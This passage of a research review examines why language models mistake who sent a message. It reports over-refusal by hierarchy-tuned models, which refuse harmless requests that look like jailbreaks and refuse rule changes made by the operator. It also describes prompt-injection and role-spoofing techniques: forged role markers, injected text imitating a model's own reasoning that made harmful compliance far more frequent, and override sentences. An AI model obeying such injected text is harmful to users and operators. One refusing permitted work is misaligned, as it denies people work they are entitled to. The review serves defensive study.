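Instruction tuning came next. Every message now had genuine special tokens and a correct role word, and training corrected only what the assistant wrote. By the end, the network was nearly perfect on ordinary conversations, but when a tool's message contained tokens in the user's style, it responded as if the user had spoken. It attended almost entirely to the content of nearby messages and ignored the labels, so imitation markers had no effect if the content stayed in the tool's style.

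In the last stage, adversarial training, half of the conversations had a user or tool message containing content in the other's style, and the correct reply still depended on the true sender. The network learned to resist misleading content by attending to the latest role word at the start of a message. But it did not distinguish genuine markers from imitations, so a forgery that had failed after instruction tuning now succeeded.

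| Test | After instruction tuning | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | Correct | Correct |
| Another role's style, no imitation markers | Fooled | Correct |
| Imitation markers, original style | Correct | Fooled |
| Imitation markers and another role's style | Fooled | Fooled |

In the last stage, the network replaced one shortcut with another. An attack that used both cues worked throughout, with only a small drop in success after adversarial training. A developer who tested only for misleading content would wrongly conclude that the last stage had fixed the problem.

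The experiment's design made this outcome possible. The imitation markers were the same tokens that separated messages in a tenth of the pretraining data, so they were a reliable signal at that stage. No later stage included them in a misleading place, so the network was never trained to stop relying on them. Real pretraining data also contain transcripts and chat logs, but these are unlikely to make up a tenth of the total, and their markers vary much more. Networks with three layers gave similar results.

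### Whether larger models learn the same way

These experiments may not represent frontier models. The toy network reads documents of at most 256 tokens, and Wang and colleagues used older models with 8 and 9 billion parameters. Frontier developers train much larger models on far more varied conversations, many of which include attacks.

Making models larger would not by itself remove the problem, since even a two-layer network can read the label correctly. The problem depends on whether training contains enough cases in which the other cues lead to the wrong answer. The evidence on size is consistent with this. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that larger models learned more from the study's reliability strings. Shaib and colleagues found that models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters relied on sentence structure, with and without instruction tuning, and found signs of the same reliance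 in GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick.

Laddha and colleagues found that, within the Qwen 3.5 family, a larger model was much better than a smaller one at applying a ranking spelled out in the text, but the order of the lines affected both just as much. Without written-out reasoning, the score for following explicitly numbered priorities rose from 51 per cent in the 0.8-billion-parameter model to 94 per cent in the 27-billion-parameter model. The small model followed the first of two conflicting lines in a message 85 per cent of the time, and the large model did so 89 per cent of the time.

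Frontier models also make the errors that the shortcut explanation predicts, including acting on forged user messages. When Edelman and colleagues asked models whether a snippet had come from a tool, Gemini 3.6 Flash was rarely fooled by misleading content but was fooled by imitation markers, like the toy network after adversarial training. GPT-5.4 made more errors with misleading content than with imitation markers. These results depend on the question's wording, so the two models may differ less than they appear to. Qwen3.5-27B stayed vulnerable to markers in its own format after fine-tuning against misleading content.

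Balp-Straffon and colleagues sorted their eight models into three groups, and the models in one group did treat the system channel as a sign of authority. The shortcut explanation allows for this, since models with different training data should learn different mixtures of cues. But almost any mixture would fit the explanation, so it is hard to refute from behaviour alone. A stronger test would compare a model's errors with how often style, position and label disagree in its training conversations. Outsiders can do this for models with public training data, but not for frontier models whose developers keep theirs private.

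## Whether models mistake the sender or obey despite knowing it

A model may act on a request planted in a web page because it mistakes the request for a message from its user (misperception). It may also comply even though its internal state correctly marks the request as part of the page (disobedience). "Knowing" the source here means that the model's activations carry the text's true role in a form that its later computation can use.

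The difference affects the choice of remedy, because a stricter ranking of roles can help only against disobedience. Compliance rates alone don't separate the two. Ye and colleagues point out that when researchers swap instructions between roles and the output stays the same, the model may have missed the swap, or it may have registered the swap and ignored the ranking. Other tests are more informative:

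| Test | Expected under misperception | Expected under disobedience |
|---|---|---|
| Read the role from the model's activations | The role that the text imitates | The role on the label |
| Remove the imitation but keep the request | Compliance falls sharply | Compliance changes little |
| Ask the model who sent the text | It names the imitated sender | It names the true channel |
| Shift the internal reading towards the true role | Compliance falls | Compliance stays the same |

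### How role probes work

In a paper published at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2026, Ye and colleagues read roles from activations with role probes. For each token, a probe takes the vector h of activations at one layer and computes

P(role r) = exp(w_r · h + b_r) / Σ_s exp(w_s · h + b_s).

Training sets a weight vector w and a constant b for each of five roles: system, user, tool, the model's reasoning, and the assistant's answer. The sum is over all five roles, and the result is a probability for each one.

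Style and label nearly always agree in ordinary conversations, so the researchers trained the probes on 250 passages of web text instead. They put a copy of each passage under each of the five role labels, so the wording gives no clue to the right answer. The probes can succeed only by detecting how a label changes the activations of the words after it.

The researchers left out the activations of the markers, which would have revealed the role. Because an assistant's answer normally comes later, after some reasoning, they also added random filler to keep the passages at matching positions. They accepted a probe only if it could also identify the roles in real conversations, which were not in its training data.

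### When label and style disagree

Ye and colleagues' main illustration is a short conversation between a user and gpt-oss-20b about growing tomatoes. They ran it through the model with correct labels, with no labels, and with the whole conversation inside one user message. The table shows the average probability that the probe gave to each text's original role.

| Original role of the text | Correct labels | No labels | All labelled as user |
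|---|---|---|---|
| Model's reasoning | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| Assistant's answer | 96% | 92% | 92% |
| User's message | 74% | 75% | 82% |

The labels made very little difference. When the model's former reasoning was inside a user message, the probe gave it only a 2 per cent probability of being user text. The probe had learned only how labels affect the activations for neutral text, so its response to unlabelled reasoning means that a reasoning style moves the activations in much the same direction as a reasoning label. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model has one internal feature for both, although they add in a note that they observed overlapping linear projections.

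They repeated the test on four models with 200 real conversations, this time putting each whole conversation inside a tool message, as happens when a web page contains text in a user's style. The table shows the probes' readings for the users' messages.

| Model | User label: read as user | Tool label: read as user | Tool label: read as tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
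| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The assistant's style was even harder to override. Text in that style still scored 85 to 98 per cent as the assistant's when it had a tool label.

Style clearly outweighs the label along the directions these probes use, but the label still lowered the user reading by 3 to 12 points. The label's effect may be larger than it looks, because the probabilities for all roles must add up to 100 per cent, so a strong signal from style can hide a weaker one from the label.

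### Removing the imitation

An internal reading matters for safety only if it affects what the model does. Ye and colleagues tested this by adding text that imitates a model's own reasoning to 313 harmful requests, which they gave to six OpenAI models, from gpt-oss-20b to GPT-5. The models complied at most 4 per cent of the time without the added text, and about 60 per cent of the time on average with it. Compliance with the added text ranged from 17 to 52 per cent in the GPT-5 family and was over 80 per cent in the other models.

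Absurd justifications, such as the colour of the user's shirt, succeeded almost as often as plausible ones (60 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent). A model that recognised the text as someone else's argument should have rejected the absurd ones far more often. If it mistook the text for its own finished reasoning, it had less reason to check it.

The researchers then had another language model rewrite each passage in ordinary prose while keeping its argument. The success rate fell from 61 to 10 per cent. In gpt-oss-20b, the probe's average reasoning score for the injected text fell from 79 to 29 per cent. The model's genuine reasoning scored 68 per cent, less than the original injected text. Both versions made the same case for complying, so persuasion is a poor explanation for the drop in success.

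Smaller changes had smaller effects. Normalising only the clipped sentence structure reduced the success rate to 26 per cent, replacing the most characteristic two-word phrase reduced it to 42 per cent, and changing the pronouns reduced it to 58 per cent. The reasoning score also fell most with the first change and least with the last.

Ye and colleagues also pooled the 626 original and rewritten passages and grouped them by reasoning score. The attack succeeded 9 per cent of the time in the lowest-scoring group and 90 per cent in the highest. But rewriting had removed the style from half of the passages, so much of this gradient may reflect the effect already shown by the rewriting test. A similar gradient among the original passages alone would be stronger evidence.

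### Stating a role in plain words

Users have no uniform style that a researcher could remove, so Ye and colleagues needed a different test for web text made to look as if it came from the user. They kept one harmful command word for word and varied the text around it in 212 ways. Some versions included a plain statement of who had sent the command, others used the message formats of other models, and a few gave no indication of role. They had an agent running on gpt-oss-20b summarise a web page containing the command, and measured the probe's user score on only the words of the command.

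Naming the user as the sender raised the user score. Versions that named the user made up 24 per cent of the set but all of the top 5 per cent by score. In 1,000 attempts, the agent carried out the command 2 per cent of the time in the group with the lowest user scores and 70 per cent in the group with the highest.

A claim to come from the user might work for reasons unrelated to the internal reading. To check this, the researchers fitted an equation that includes both the user score U, from 0 to 1, and the claimed role:

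log-odds of success = −2.16 + 6.01 × U + 0.84 (if the text claims the user role) − 0.64 (if it claims the tool role).

For a command that claims to come from the assistant, the equation gives a success rate of about 10 per cent when U is 0 and about 70 per cent when U is 0.5. So the internal reading helps predict success even among versions that claim the same role. This is only an association, because the researchers changed the surrounding text rather than the reading itself.

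Position similarly affects what models perceive as system text. Ye and colleagues removed the labels from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns, and inserted gpt-oss-20b's standard system prompt, correctly labelled, at the hundredth token. Unlabelled text at the start got a system score near 100 per cent, but the real system prompt got about 5 per cent. Models that seem to disobey a system prompt may therefore sometimes have failed to recognise it as one.

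The researchers tested this on 160 of Geng and colleagues' conflicts between system and user instructions. The ratio of system score to user score predicted which instruction the model would follow with an AUC of 0.74, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The number of tokens had an AUC of 0.59. The relationship is moderate, which leaves room for other causes.

### Asking models who sent a message

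A more direct test is to ask the model. Edelman and colleagues placed a prepared conversation in the context, picked a snippet that occurred only once, and asked whether the message containing it was a tool result. They then compared the model's scores for "Yes" and "No" as its next word.

One version merged several consecutive messages from a real agent conversation into a single message, so that a user's words might appear under a tool label with no false markers around them. The other version filled every message with random web text, which made style useless as a clue, and surrounded some of the text with imitation markers. In these tests, misleading content fooled GPT-5.4 more often, and imitation markers fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash more often.

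That difference depends partly on the question's wording, but it still qualifies the claim that style is decisive. Style overrode genuine labels in Ye and colleagues' probes, but their main comparisons contained no imitation markers that a model could have relied on instead. Edelman and colleagues' experiments on Qwen3.5-27B suggest that the two cues affect the model at least partly independently. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of the model to resist misleading content and another to resist imitation markers, then tested both on examples that neither copy had seen. The table shows how often each copy named the source correctly.

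| Test | Before fine-tuning | Trained on misleading content | Trained on imitation markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Misleading content | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Imitations of Qwen's own markers | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Imitations of other markers | 0% | 36% | 100% |

If content and markers reached the model's answer only through a single shared signal, training against one should have helped more with the other.

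Edelman and colleagues also compared models' behaviour with their answers about who sent a message. The user quoted part of an earlier message and asked whether the user had sent it. Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B wrongly attributed part of a tool result to someone else only when that part came from a successful injection. If the models had obeyed the injection despite knowing its source, they should have correctly said afterwards that it came from a tool. This is the best behavioural evidence that role spoofing works by making models mistake the sender.

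However, such answers are easy to manipulate. When the injected text also included instructions for answering questions about sources, Gemma almost never misattributed it and Qwen did so only 25 per cent of the time, but the attacks still worked. Edelman and colleagues' role probes flagged every one of these injections. A model can therefore name the correct source when asked and still act as if the text came from someone else.

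### Conflicts without a disguise

The argument that models knowingly disobey the system message rests mainly on open conflicts, in which a genuine system message and a genuine user message ask for incompatible things. Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested eight models on such conflicts. Every model followed each kind of instruction at least 94 per cent of the time when nothing opposed it. In conflicts, the share of replies that followed the system message ranged from 10 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B to 96 per cent.

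To find out how much the channel contributed, they compared each conflict with a control in which both instructions were in one user message:

channel effect = C(system message) − C(first in the user message).

C is the share of replies that follow the same instruction in each arrangement. The effect was +0.45 in Gemma-4-31B, +0.20 in gpt-oss-20b and +0.19 in Gemma-4-E4B. It was close to zero in Gemma-3-27B and Gemma-4-E2B and negative in Qwen2.5-7B (−0.15) and in the two Llama models (−0.26 and −0.29).

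A model that couldn't detect the change would score zero, so the negative scores suggest that the Llama models do detect it but give the system message less weight. That would be a fairly clear case of disobedience rather than a mistake about the sender. But the control also removes the boundary between the two instructions, and Laddha and colleagues found that the first of two conflicting lines loses much of its advantage when the lines move into separate messages. A model that recognised message boundaries but not roles could therefore also score below zero.

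The effect for Gemma-3-27B was only +0.02, which fits either explanation. Its chat template has no system role and adds the system text to the user's message, so the two arrangements have the same roles and message boundaries. A better control would put the two instructions in consecutive user messages.

Some models mention the conflict in their replies, as Gemma-3-27B did in 34 per cent of conflicts and Gemma-4-E4B in 15 per cent. A model can notice that two instructions contradict each other without knowing who gave them, so these remarks don't prove that it knows the sources and disregards their ranking. Gemma-3-27B had no system label to read. Such remarks were also uncommon in Laddha and colleagues' 14 open models, where at most 3 per cent of the replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions flagged the conflict or hedged.

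### What a readable outcome reveals

Balp-Straffon and colleagues also trained a linear probe to predict whether Llama-3.1-8B's reply would follow the system or the user, using the model's activations at the last token before the reply. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two outcomes, was 0.97, where guessing scores 0.5. Surface features alone (the type of conflict, the wording style and which role gave which instruction) were enough for 0.80, because Llama nearly always resolves some conflicts the same way. The activations therefore added 17 points. Probes on Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b reached 0.95 and 0.93, which were 20 and 16 points above what surface features gave.

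This shows that the outcome is present in the activations before the model writes anything, but not that the model identifies the source. Balp-Straffon and colleagues expected a readable signal, since a model that doesn't always follow the same side has to differ internally between the two cases. The system's instruction also came first in every conflict, so the results can't distinguish a signal for "follow the system" from one for "follow the earlier instruction". The same probe could be run on the controls, where both instructions come from the user. If it still predicted whether the first instruction would win, it would be tracking order.

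The signal doesn't generalise well either. In Qwen2.5-7B, probes trained on one category of conflict averaged 0.68 within that category and 0.50, which is chance, on other categories. In gpt-oss-20b, the averages were 0.65 and 0.56. A general representation of whose instruction should win would probably transfer better across categories.

The researchers then tested whether the signal could alter the outcome by steering the model, which means adding a fixed vector to its activations while it writes. On four kinds of conflict in Llama-3.1-8B, they averaged the directions of four probes and added the result at layer 12. Among coherent replies, the share that followed the system message rose from 13.2% to 53.0%.

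With lists and opening words, steering made the model more likely to follow the system instruction, whichever of the two instructions the system had given. With JSON, it did so only when the system instruction called for plain English and the user's called for JSON, so part of the effect may be a push away from JSON. Successful steering is also compatible with both hypotheses. The vector might make the model recognize system text more strongly as such, or it might affect which instruction the model follows after it has identified both sources.

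In *Who is In Charge?*, Zeng (2025) studied the same model with an expanded set of Geng and colleagues' conflicts. Zeng's probes also predicted the outcome before the model replied, with an AUC above 0.89. The probe directions for conflicts between system and user were almost unrelated to those for conflicts between a majority and a minority, or a chief executive and an intern. Llama may therefore process official roles and descriptions of social standing through different internal mechanisms.

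Zeng also measured how much each instruction raised or lowered the score of the first word of the reply. The system's and user's instructions had opposite effects in 25.6 per cent of cases, and the system's instruction favoured the word the model produced in only about a tenth of those. In conflicts between a majority and a minority, opposite effects were less common, at 16.4 per cent of cases, but the majority's instruction prevailed in about 72 per cent of those. Zeng describes the opposite effects as conflict detection. They are consistent with disobedience, but a request for French and a request for English would have opposite effects even if the model could not tell who had sent them.

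Zeng also tried steering, but got a different result from Balp-Straffon and colleagues. The vector was the difference between the average activations in majority conflicts and in system–user conflicts, and Zeng hoped it would give the system message some of the majority's influence. In one pair of examples, the system message and the user disagreed about how often to use the word "like". When the system message called for at least ten uses, the steered model wrote the word 20 times. When the user asked for ten and the system message called for fewer than two, the model wrote it 339 times. The vector had strengthened the instruction to use the word often, regardless of who gave it. These are individual cases, and random vectors sometimes had effects too.

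### Changing the role signal itself

Deciding between the hypotheses would require finding a signal for the source and showing that changing it changes compliance. *Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) came closer to this. The researchers wrote user messages that contained the same command either as an instruction to follow or as a note to summarise, with and without quotation marks. A probe on the activations of Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B could tell the two uses apart with an AUC of about 0.92, even when the link between quotation marks and role was reversed after the probe was trained. Surface features such as length and punctuation gave an AUC of only 0.51.

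These small models therefore do register whether a text is an instruction or material to work on. Yet injected instructions succeeded against both models in more than 80 per cent of one set of 96 agent runs. The models may have obeyed the injected text despite recognising it as material, but they may also have misread it. The probe doesn't show which, because it used only undisguised text, and the user had said what to do with it.

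Further tests by Yu and colleagues gave mixed evidence on whether models mistake the sender. The role signal they had found in honest messages also separated successful attacks from failed ones, with an AUC of up to 0.84, as one would expect if models mistook the sender. But reducing that signal had almost no effect in one AgentDojo environment, where attacks still succeeded about a third of the time. Using a different direction, fitted to successful and failed attacks from the same environment, lowered the success rate from 34.6 to 21.2 per cent.

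The role signal may also encode more than roles. In a simpler test on Qwen-2.5-7B, the researchers took the activations from a weather request and copied their component along the role direction into a calculation request. Doing this in layers 18 to 22 switched the model's choice of tool in 82 to 98 per cent of cases. Both requests were genuine user instructions, so the direction must also carry information about what the user wants.

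Ye and colleagues linked role readings to successful attacks using only gpt-oss-20b. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) tested the link on that model and Qwen3-30B, and found it only on the first. On gpt-oss-20b, successful injections had higher user scores than failed ones at all 12 layers tested, and steering along the role direction changed how often attacks succeeded. On Qwen3-30B, the user score did not predict success, and steering along the role direction made no difference, although steering along a direction fitted to the model's behaviour did. Even on gpt-oss-20b, the injected text usually looked more like tool output than the legitimate record beside it did. At least for the attacks in this test, success seems to depend on relatively small differences in the role reading, not on the model reading the text fully as the user's.

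Russinovich also found attacks that fit neither hypothesis well, in which the model makes the tool call the user wanted but fills in a value the attacker chose. Probes on the injected text could not predict whether such an attack would succeed (AUC 0.53), but probes at the point where the model wrote the value could (0.82 to 0.90). The model typically quoted the injected sentence in its reasoning and later adopted it. It may have identified the source correctly at first, then lost track of it once the sentence became part of its own reasoning, which it has good reason to trust.

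### Limits of the probes and the models

A linear probe can find information that the model does not use. Russinovich found a direction that separated successful attacks from failed ones in new examples, but when he steered the model along it, the success rate stayed at 30 per cent. He concluded that the direction encoded the outcome of the model's decision, not its cause. Linear probes could also miss a text's true source if the model stores it in a form they cannot read.

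Even when probes are highly accurate, their results also depend on how they were trained. Balp-Straffon and colleagues fitted three standard kinds of linear probe to the same outcomes and got three largely different directions. The direction that best separated the outcomes on the four steered conflicts raised compliance with the system only to 0.156. Ye and colleagues trained their probes on single messages. Edelman and colleagues, who use role probes to detect attacks, call such probes an inconsistent tool for interpretation and got better results with probes trained on whole conversations of random tokens.

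The probing and steering experiments also covered a limited range of model sizes. Ye and colleagues probed models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the other experiments mostly used models with 7 to 30 billion. Larger models might track roles better. In the Gemma-4 family, the channel effect rose from −0.03 in the smallest model to +0.45 in the largest, though the largest has only 31 billion parameters. But GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 carried out forged requests about as often as genuine ones, as we would expect if they mistook the sender.

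Only the developers of those closed models can examine their activations. They could train a role probe on text whose style and label often disagree, so that it has to recover the label, and then run it on successful attacks. If the probe still identified the true source, that information would at least have been present in the model's activations when it complied. The developers could then strengthen that signal, leaving the request and the rest of the activations unchanged, to test whether the model had failed to use it.

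## What training on an instruction hierarchy teaches

Training on an instruction hierarchy uses conversations in which instructions from different roles agree or conflict. To apply the hierarchy, a model has to know which roles outrank others, such as developer over user, and which role wrote each line. Models usually score higher on tests of the hierarchy after this training, sometimes much higher. But a model can find the right reply in most of the training data without checking who sent what, so a higher score may come from learning something other than how to apply the hierarchy.

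### The original method

In April 2024, Wallace and colleagues generated two kinds of training examples. In the first kind, the lower-ranked instructions agree with the higher-ranked ones. A language model wrote compound requests, such as one for a twenty-line poem in Spanish, and split each into parts. The researchers placed the parts in different messages and trained a model to answer as if the whole request had been in the system message. These examples teach a model to keep following users' instructions when nothing forbids it.

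In the second kind, a lower-ranked instruction conflicts with a higher-ranked one, and the model learns to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. For web browsing, the researchers trained another model to write injections, rewarded it for confusing the first model, and planted the injections in search pages. The correct answer was the one given for the clean pages. If ignoring the instruction left nothing to answer, the model learned to refuse.

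For tasks such as translation, Wallace and colleagues treated every instruction in the submitted text as part of the text to be processed. To get correct answers, they temporarily added a system message that explained this, and used GPT-4 to discard cases where the model still followed the injected instructions. They then trained the model on the remaining answers without the added message.

All these examples train the model through its final answer, and none requires it to identify who sent an instruction. The model has to identify the sender only if it can't find the right answer another way.

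Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on this data and compared it with a copy that had the same training without the hierarchy examples. Resistance to attack improved on all their main tests, by as much as 63 per cent for attempts to extract the system message. It also improved by up to 34 per cent on types of attack left out of the training data, including jailbreaks and injections through tools other than the browser. Simply describing the ranking in a system message worked much less well.

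The tuned model followed harmless instructions nearly as often as the comparison model on most tests, but it refused more often on two. One consisted of ordinary questions about the system message, such as whether the model has a browser. The other put harmless requests inside text that resembled a jailbreak. The model refused those requests because of how the text looked, since nothing about the request or the sender justified a refusal.

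Wallace and colleagues took the model's improvement on new types of attack as a sign that it had internalised the hierarchy. A model that had learned to recognise suspicious text in general would also improve on new attacks, so the improvement doesn't show which of the two the model learned.

### How often models obeyed the system message

Geng and colleagues found that six models, including two from OpenAI, usually failed to prioritize the system message. They tested the models with the contradictory writing requirements described earlier, such as answering in English or in French. The table shows how often each model satisfied a single requirement when nothing conflicted with it, and how often it satisfied only the system message's requirement when there was a conflict. The second column covers short prompts. The third averages results for short and longer prompts across three layouts,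 and the last covers short prompts with an emphatic instruction in the system message to always follow its requirement.

| Model | No conflict | Conflict, average | Conflict, with emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 86.4% | 9.6% | 11.8% |
| Llama-8B | 80.3% | 10.1% | 10.8% |
| Llama-70B | 89.9% | 16.4% | 31.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2% | 29.9% | 32.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.4% | 45.8% | 49.4% |
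| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 40.8% | 63.8% |

The models could follow the requirements, so difficulty alone can't explain the low rates. Some failures reflect preferences between the requirements. For example, all six models preferred lower case to capitals when no role gave either requirement priority.

The two OpenAI models did best, and Geng and colleagues attribute part of their behaviour to hierarchy training. In the basic layout, GPT-4o mentioned the contradiction between the system and user requirements in 12 per cent of its replies, and it followed the user's requirement in only 0.7 per cent of those. Llama-70B followed the user in 37.7 per cent of the replies where it mentioned the contradiction. However, GPT-4o satisfied neither requirement in about half of such replies, so it had learned to disregard the user's requirement more reliably than it had learned to obey the system message.

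Newer models show a similar difference. Laddha and colleagues found that when a policy at the start of the system message conflicted with later lines, every Qwen model they tested followed the later lines in most cases. By contrast, gpt-oss, which OpenAI trained on the hierarchy, followed a policy at the start of the developer message in most of the conflicts where it took an action. The comparison suggests that hierarchy training can change which instruction a model follows, but the families differ in many other ways, and the comparison doesn't show what the model uses to decide.

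### Moving an override from the user to the system

Wang and colleagues tested this by giving a tuned model the same sentence in two roles. They fine-tuned a GPT-3.5 model on data built following Wallace and colleagues' method, then wrote 50 test cases in fields such as finance, law and health care. In each case, the system message described an assistant and gave the exact words for refusing certain requests, and the user made one of those requests.

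In one version, the user's message also contained a sentence telling the model to ignore its restrictions, and in the other, the same sentence came at the end of the system message. The researchers sampled ten replies to each prompt.

| Model | Refusals, override from user | Refusals, override from system | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before hierarchy training | 100% | 74% | 26 points |
| After hierarchy training | 99.8% | 99.2% | 0.6 points |

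The original model responded differently to the two senders. After training on the hierarchy, it refused almost every time, and the difference between the senders shrank to about three replies in 500.

One would expect this from a model that has learned to refuse whenever it sees an override sentence. In this kind of training data, such sentences appear only in lower-ranked messages, and the usual tests put them there too. The rules "refuse when the text tries to cancel a restriction" and "refuse when a user tries to cancel a restriction" therefore give the same answer on every training example and on those tests. They give different answers only when the sentence is moved to the system message, and in that case the tuned model behaved as though the role did not matter.

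This evidence is limited because Wang and colleagues tested their own reconstruction of the method, not OpenAI's model, and used only one override sentence. The altered system message also contradicts itself, so a cautious model might reasonably refuse. OpenAI's ranking favours the override, though, because a later instruction replaces an earlier one from the same role. A fairer test would have the developer lift the restriction in ordinary language, with a reason, and have a user make the same statement. If the tuned model still refused both, it would be hard to doubt that it was relying on pattern recognition.

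Refusing both versions is safe for an operator worried only about strangers. It becomes a problem when the operator wants to change a rule and the model treats the change as an attack. The model is also vulnerable to attacks that don't resemble those in its training, because it hasn't learned to refuse based on the role.

### IH-Challenge and its three pitfalls

OpenAI later addressed part of this problem with *IH-Challenge*, a dataset for reinforcement learning that it published in March 2026. In reinforcement learning, a model tries different replies, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In the accompanying post, OpenAI lists three ways such training can go wrong.

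A model may fail a test because the instructions are too hard to follow, even if it correctly judged which one takes priority. Rewarding it for success would then teach it to count words or handle complicated formats rather than to follow the hierarchy. OpenAI therefore made the tasks easy.

Developers often use another language model to judge which replies to reward, but this judge may also be wrong because conflicts between instructions can be subtle. In one example from the paper, the system message requires one of three lowercase labels, and an attack in the developer message tells the model to use a capital letter. The model correctly answers in lower case, but the judge marks the attack as successful. Every task in IH-Challenge instead has a short Python script that checks the reply.

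Finally, a model may find a shortcut, such as refusing whenever a password comes up. OpenAI varied the tasks so that no single habit would earn a high reward on all of them. Some tasks impose one requirement, and others combine two to six. In a third group, the model must process the user's text according to fixed rules. In the last group, harmless requests look forbidden, and a refusal counts as a failure. For example, the system message requires the model to keep a PIN secret, and the user asks for a made-up number to use in a test.

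The dataset's ranking rule starts with the set of all possible replies, B₀, and goes through the roles from system to tool. If Cᵢ is the set of replies that satisfy the instructions of role i, then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets share at least one reply, and otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁.

Each role can narrow the options left by the roles above it, but can't remove every option. The rule depends on knowing which role each instruction came from, so it can't help a model that has misidentified the sender.

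### One task from start to finish

In one published task, the developer message contains instructions for classifying the next user message by market trend. It lists words that indicate a rise, a fall or no change. If the user message contains words from only one list, the model must name that trend and the first such word. Other rules cover messages with words from several lists or from none. The reply must have exactly three lines in a fixed format.

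A second language model, without safety training, writes an attack to fill the empty user message. It tries each draft on the current version of the model in training, checks whether the script accepts the reply, and revises the draft within a fixed number of attempts. The model in training then produces several replies to the final message, and the script scores each one.

Suppose the attacker writes that the old format no longer applies and asks for a poem about higher prices. The only listed word in the message is "higher", which is on the list for a rise, so the correct reply reports a rise and gives "higher" as the cue, in three lines. Neither a poem nor a refusal is rewarded. To earn the reward, the model has to treat the whole message as text to classify, including the part worded as an instruction.

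The attacker keeps testing the current model, so the attacks get harder as the model improves. The script stays valid whatever the attacker writes, because the correct reply depends on the developer's rules and the literal text of the user's message. OpenAI allowed attacks only in lower-ranked messages because no script prepared in advance could determine the correct answer if the attacker could also write in the top-ranked message.

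### Results for GPT-5 Mini

OpenAI trained GPT-5 Mini on these tasks to produce GPT-5 Mini-R. Averaged over 16 tests, the new model resisted 94.1 per cent of attacks, up from 84.1 per cent before the training. The table shows some of the scores, where higher is better.

| Test | GPT-5 Mini | GPT-5 Mini-R |
|---|---|---|
| TensorTrust attacks, system against user | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| TensorTrust attacks, developer against user | 0.76 | 0.91 |
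| Longer conversations, system against user | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Longer conversations, developer against user | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Longer conversations, system against developer | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| OpenAI's own prompt injection test | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| CyberSecEval 2, a public test that includes injections | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Harmless requests based on TensorTrust | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Chat answers preferred to those of OpenAI's o1 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
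| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

Training also made the model more resistant to people who could adapt their attacks. OpenAI recruited 127 remote workers and paid them bonuses for success. They broke GPT-5 Mini on 36.2 per cent of the tasks they attempted and the trained model, GPT-5 Mini-R, on 11.7 per cent, although they made more attempts per task against the trained model. When the model also reviewed its own reply, the rate fell to 7.1 per cent. With a safety policy in the system message, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6 to 0.7 per cent.

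Scores on science and mathematics questions hardly changed. The preference score fell by about an eighth, from 0.46 to 0.40, although OpenAI describes this as a slight regression. The drop suggests that users would like the trained model's style less.

Training did not improve how the model handled conflicts between system and developer messages, although it had as much room to improve there as in conflicts with users. If the training had strengthened every step of the ranking equally, this score should have risen too. The four tasks printed in full in the paper all put the attack in a user message, so the model may mainly have learned to resist users. OpenAI doesn't explain the result, but a shortage of developer-level attacks in the training data would be enough to cause it.

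OpenAI also tested a version trained without the tasks that penalise refusing harmless requests. Its average resistance to attack was slightly higher, at 95.7 per cent compared with 94.1, so a developer who measured only resistance would have chosen it. But this version refused too much. The score for answering harmless requests fell from 0.950 to 0.831, and helpfulness on safety-related conversations fell from 0.773 to 0.613.

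### Real and apparent senders

A test of whether GPT-5 Mini-R recognises senders would have to vary the real sender and the apparent sender independently. With two roles, that gives four cases.

| Real sender | Text appears to come from | Correct response | In IH-Challenge's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | System | Follow it | Yes |
| User | User | Follow it unless it conflicts with the system | Yes |
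| User | System | Give it only a user's authority | Yes, in one set of attacks |
| System | User | Follow it | None reported |

The third case is the false log of system instructions described earlier. OpenAI kept this strategy out of training, and the trained model resisted it significantly better than the original. But a model could resist it by rejecting any text that imitates a system record. Without the fourth case, nobody can tell whether the model would also reject a genuine system message in the same format.

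The tests with harmless requests come closest to filling the gap. They change the higher-ranked instruction so that it permits what the user wants, for example by stating that the PIN is not secret. GPT-5 Mini-R scored 0.90 on the TensorTrust version after training, almost the same as before. It seems to have avoided the extreme over-refusal of Wang and colleagues' model, which refused in 99.2 per cent of cases after the system message lifted its restrictions.

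However, OpenAI didn't report what happens when the same permission comes from the user. The model may accept permission because it comes from the system message, or because it is calmly worded while the attacks are not. Putting identically worded permission in each role would show which explanation is right, and the existing scripts could grade the results.

### The same instruction in both roles

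A newer dataset, from *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues, 2026), does move instructions between roles. It pairs simple text operations so that each message asks the model to process the other. In one example, the system message asks for the user's message inside a pair of tags, and the user asks for the system message with its upper and lower case swapped. The correct reply is the user's request, unchanged, inside the tags.

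Each operation appears in system messages and in user messages, and swapping the two reverses the correct answer. So a model can't use the type of task as a shortcut, as Wang and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama model did. Simple programs carry out both operations, so the researchers also know exactly what the right and wrong replies are.

To measure the effect, Chen and colleagues divided a model's score with a conflict by its score on the same task without one:

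conflict resistance = A(conflict) / A(no conflict).

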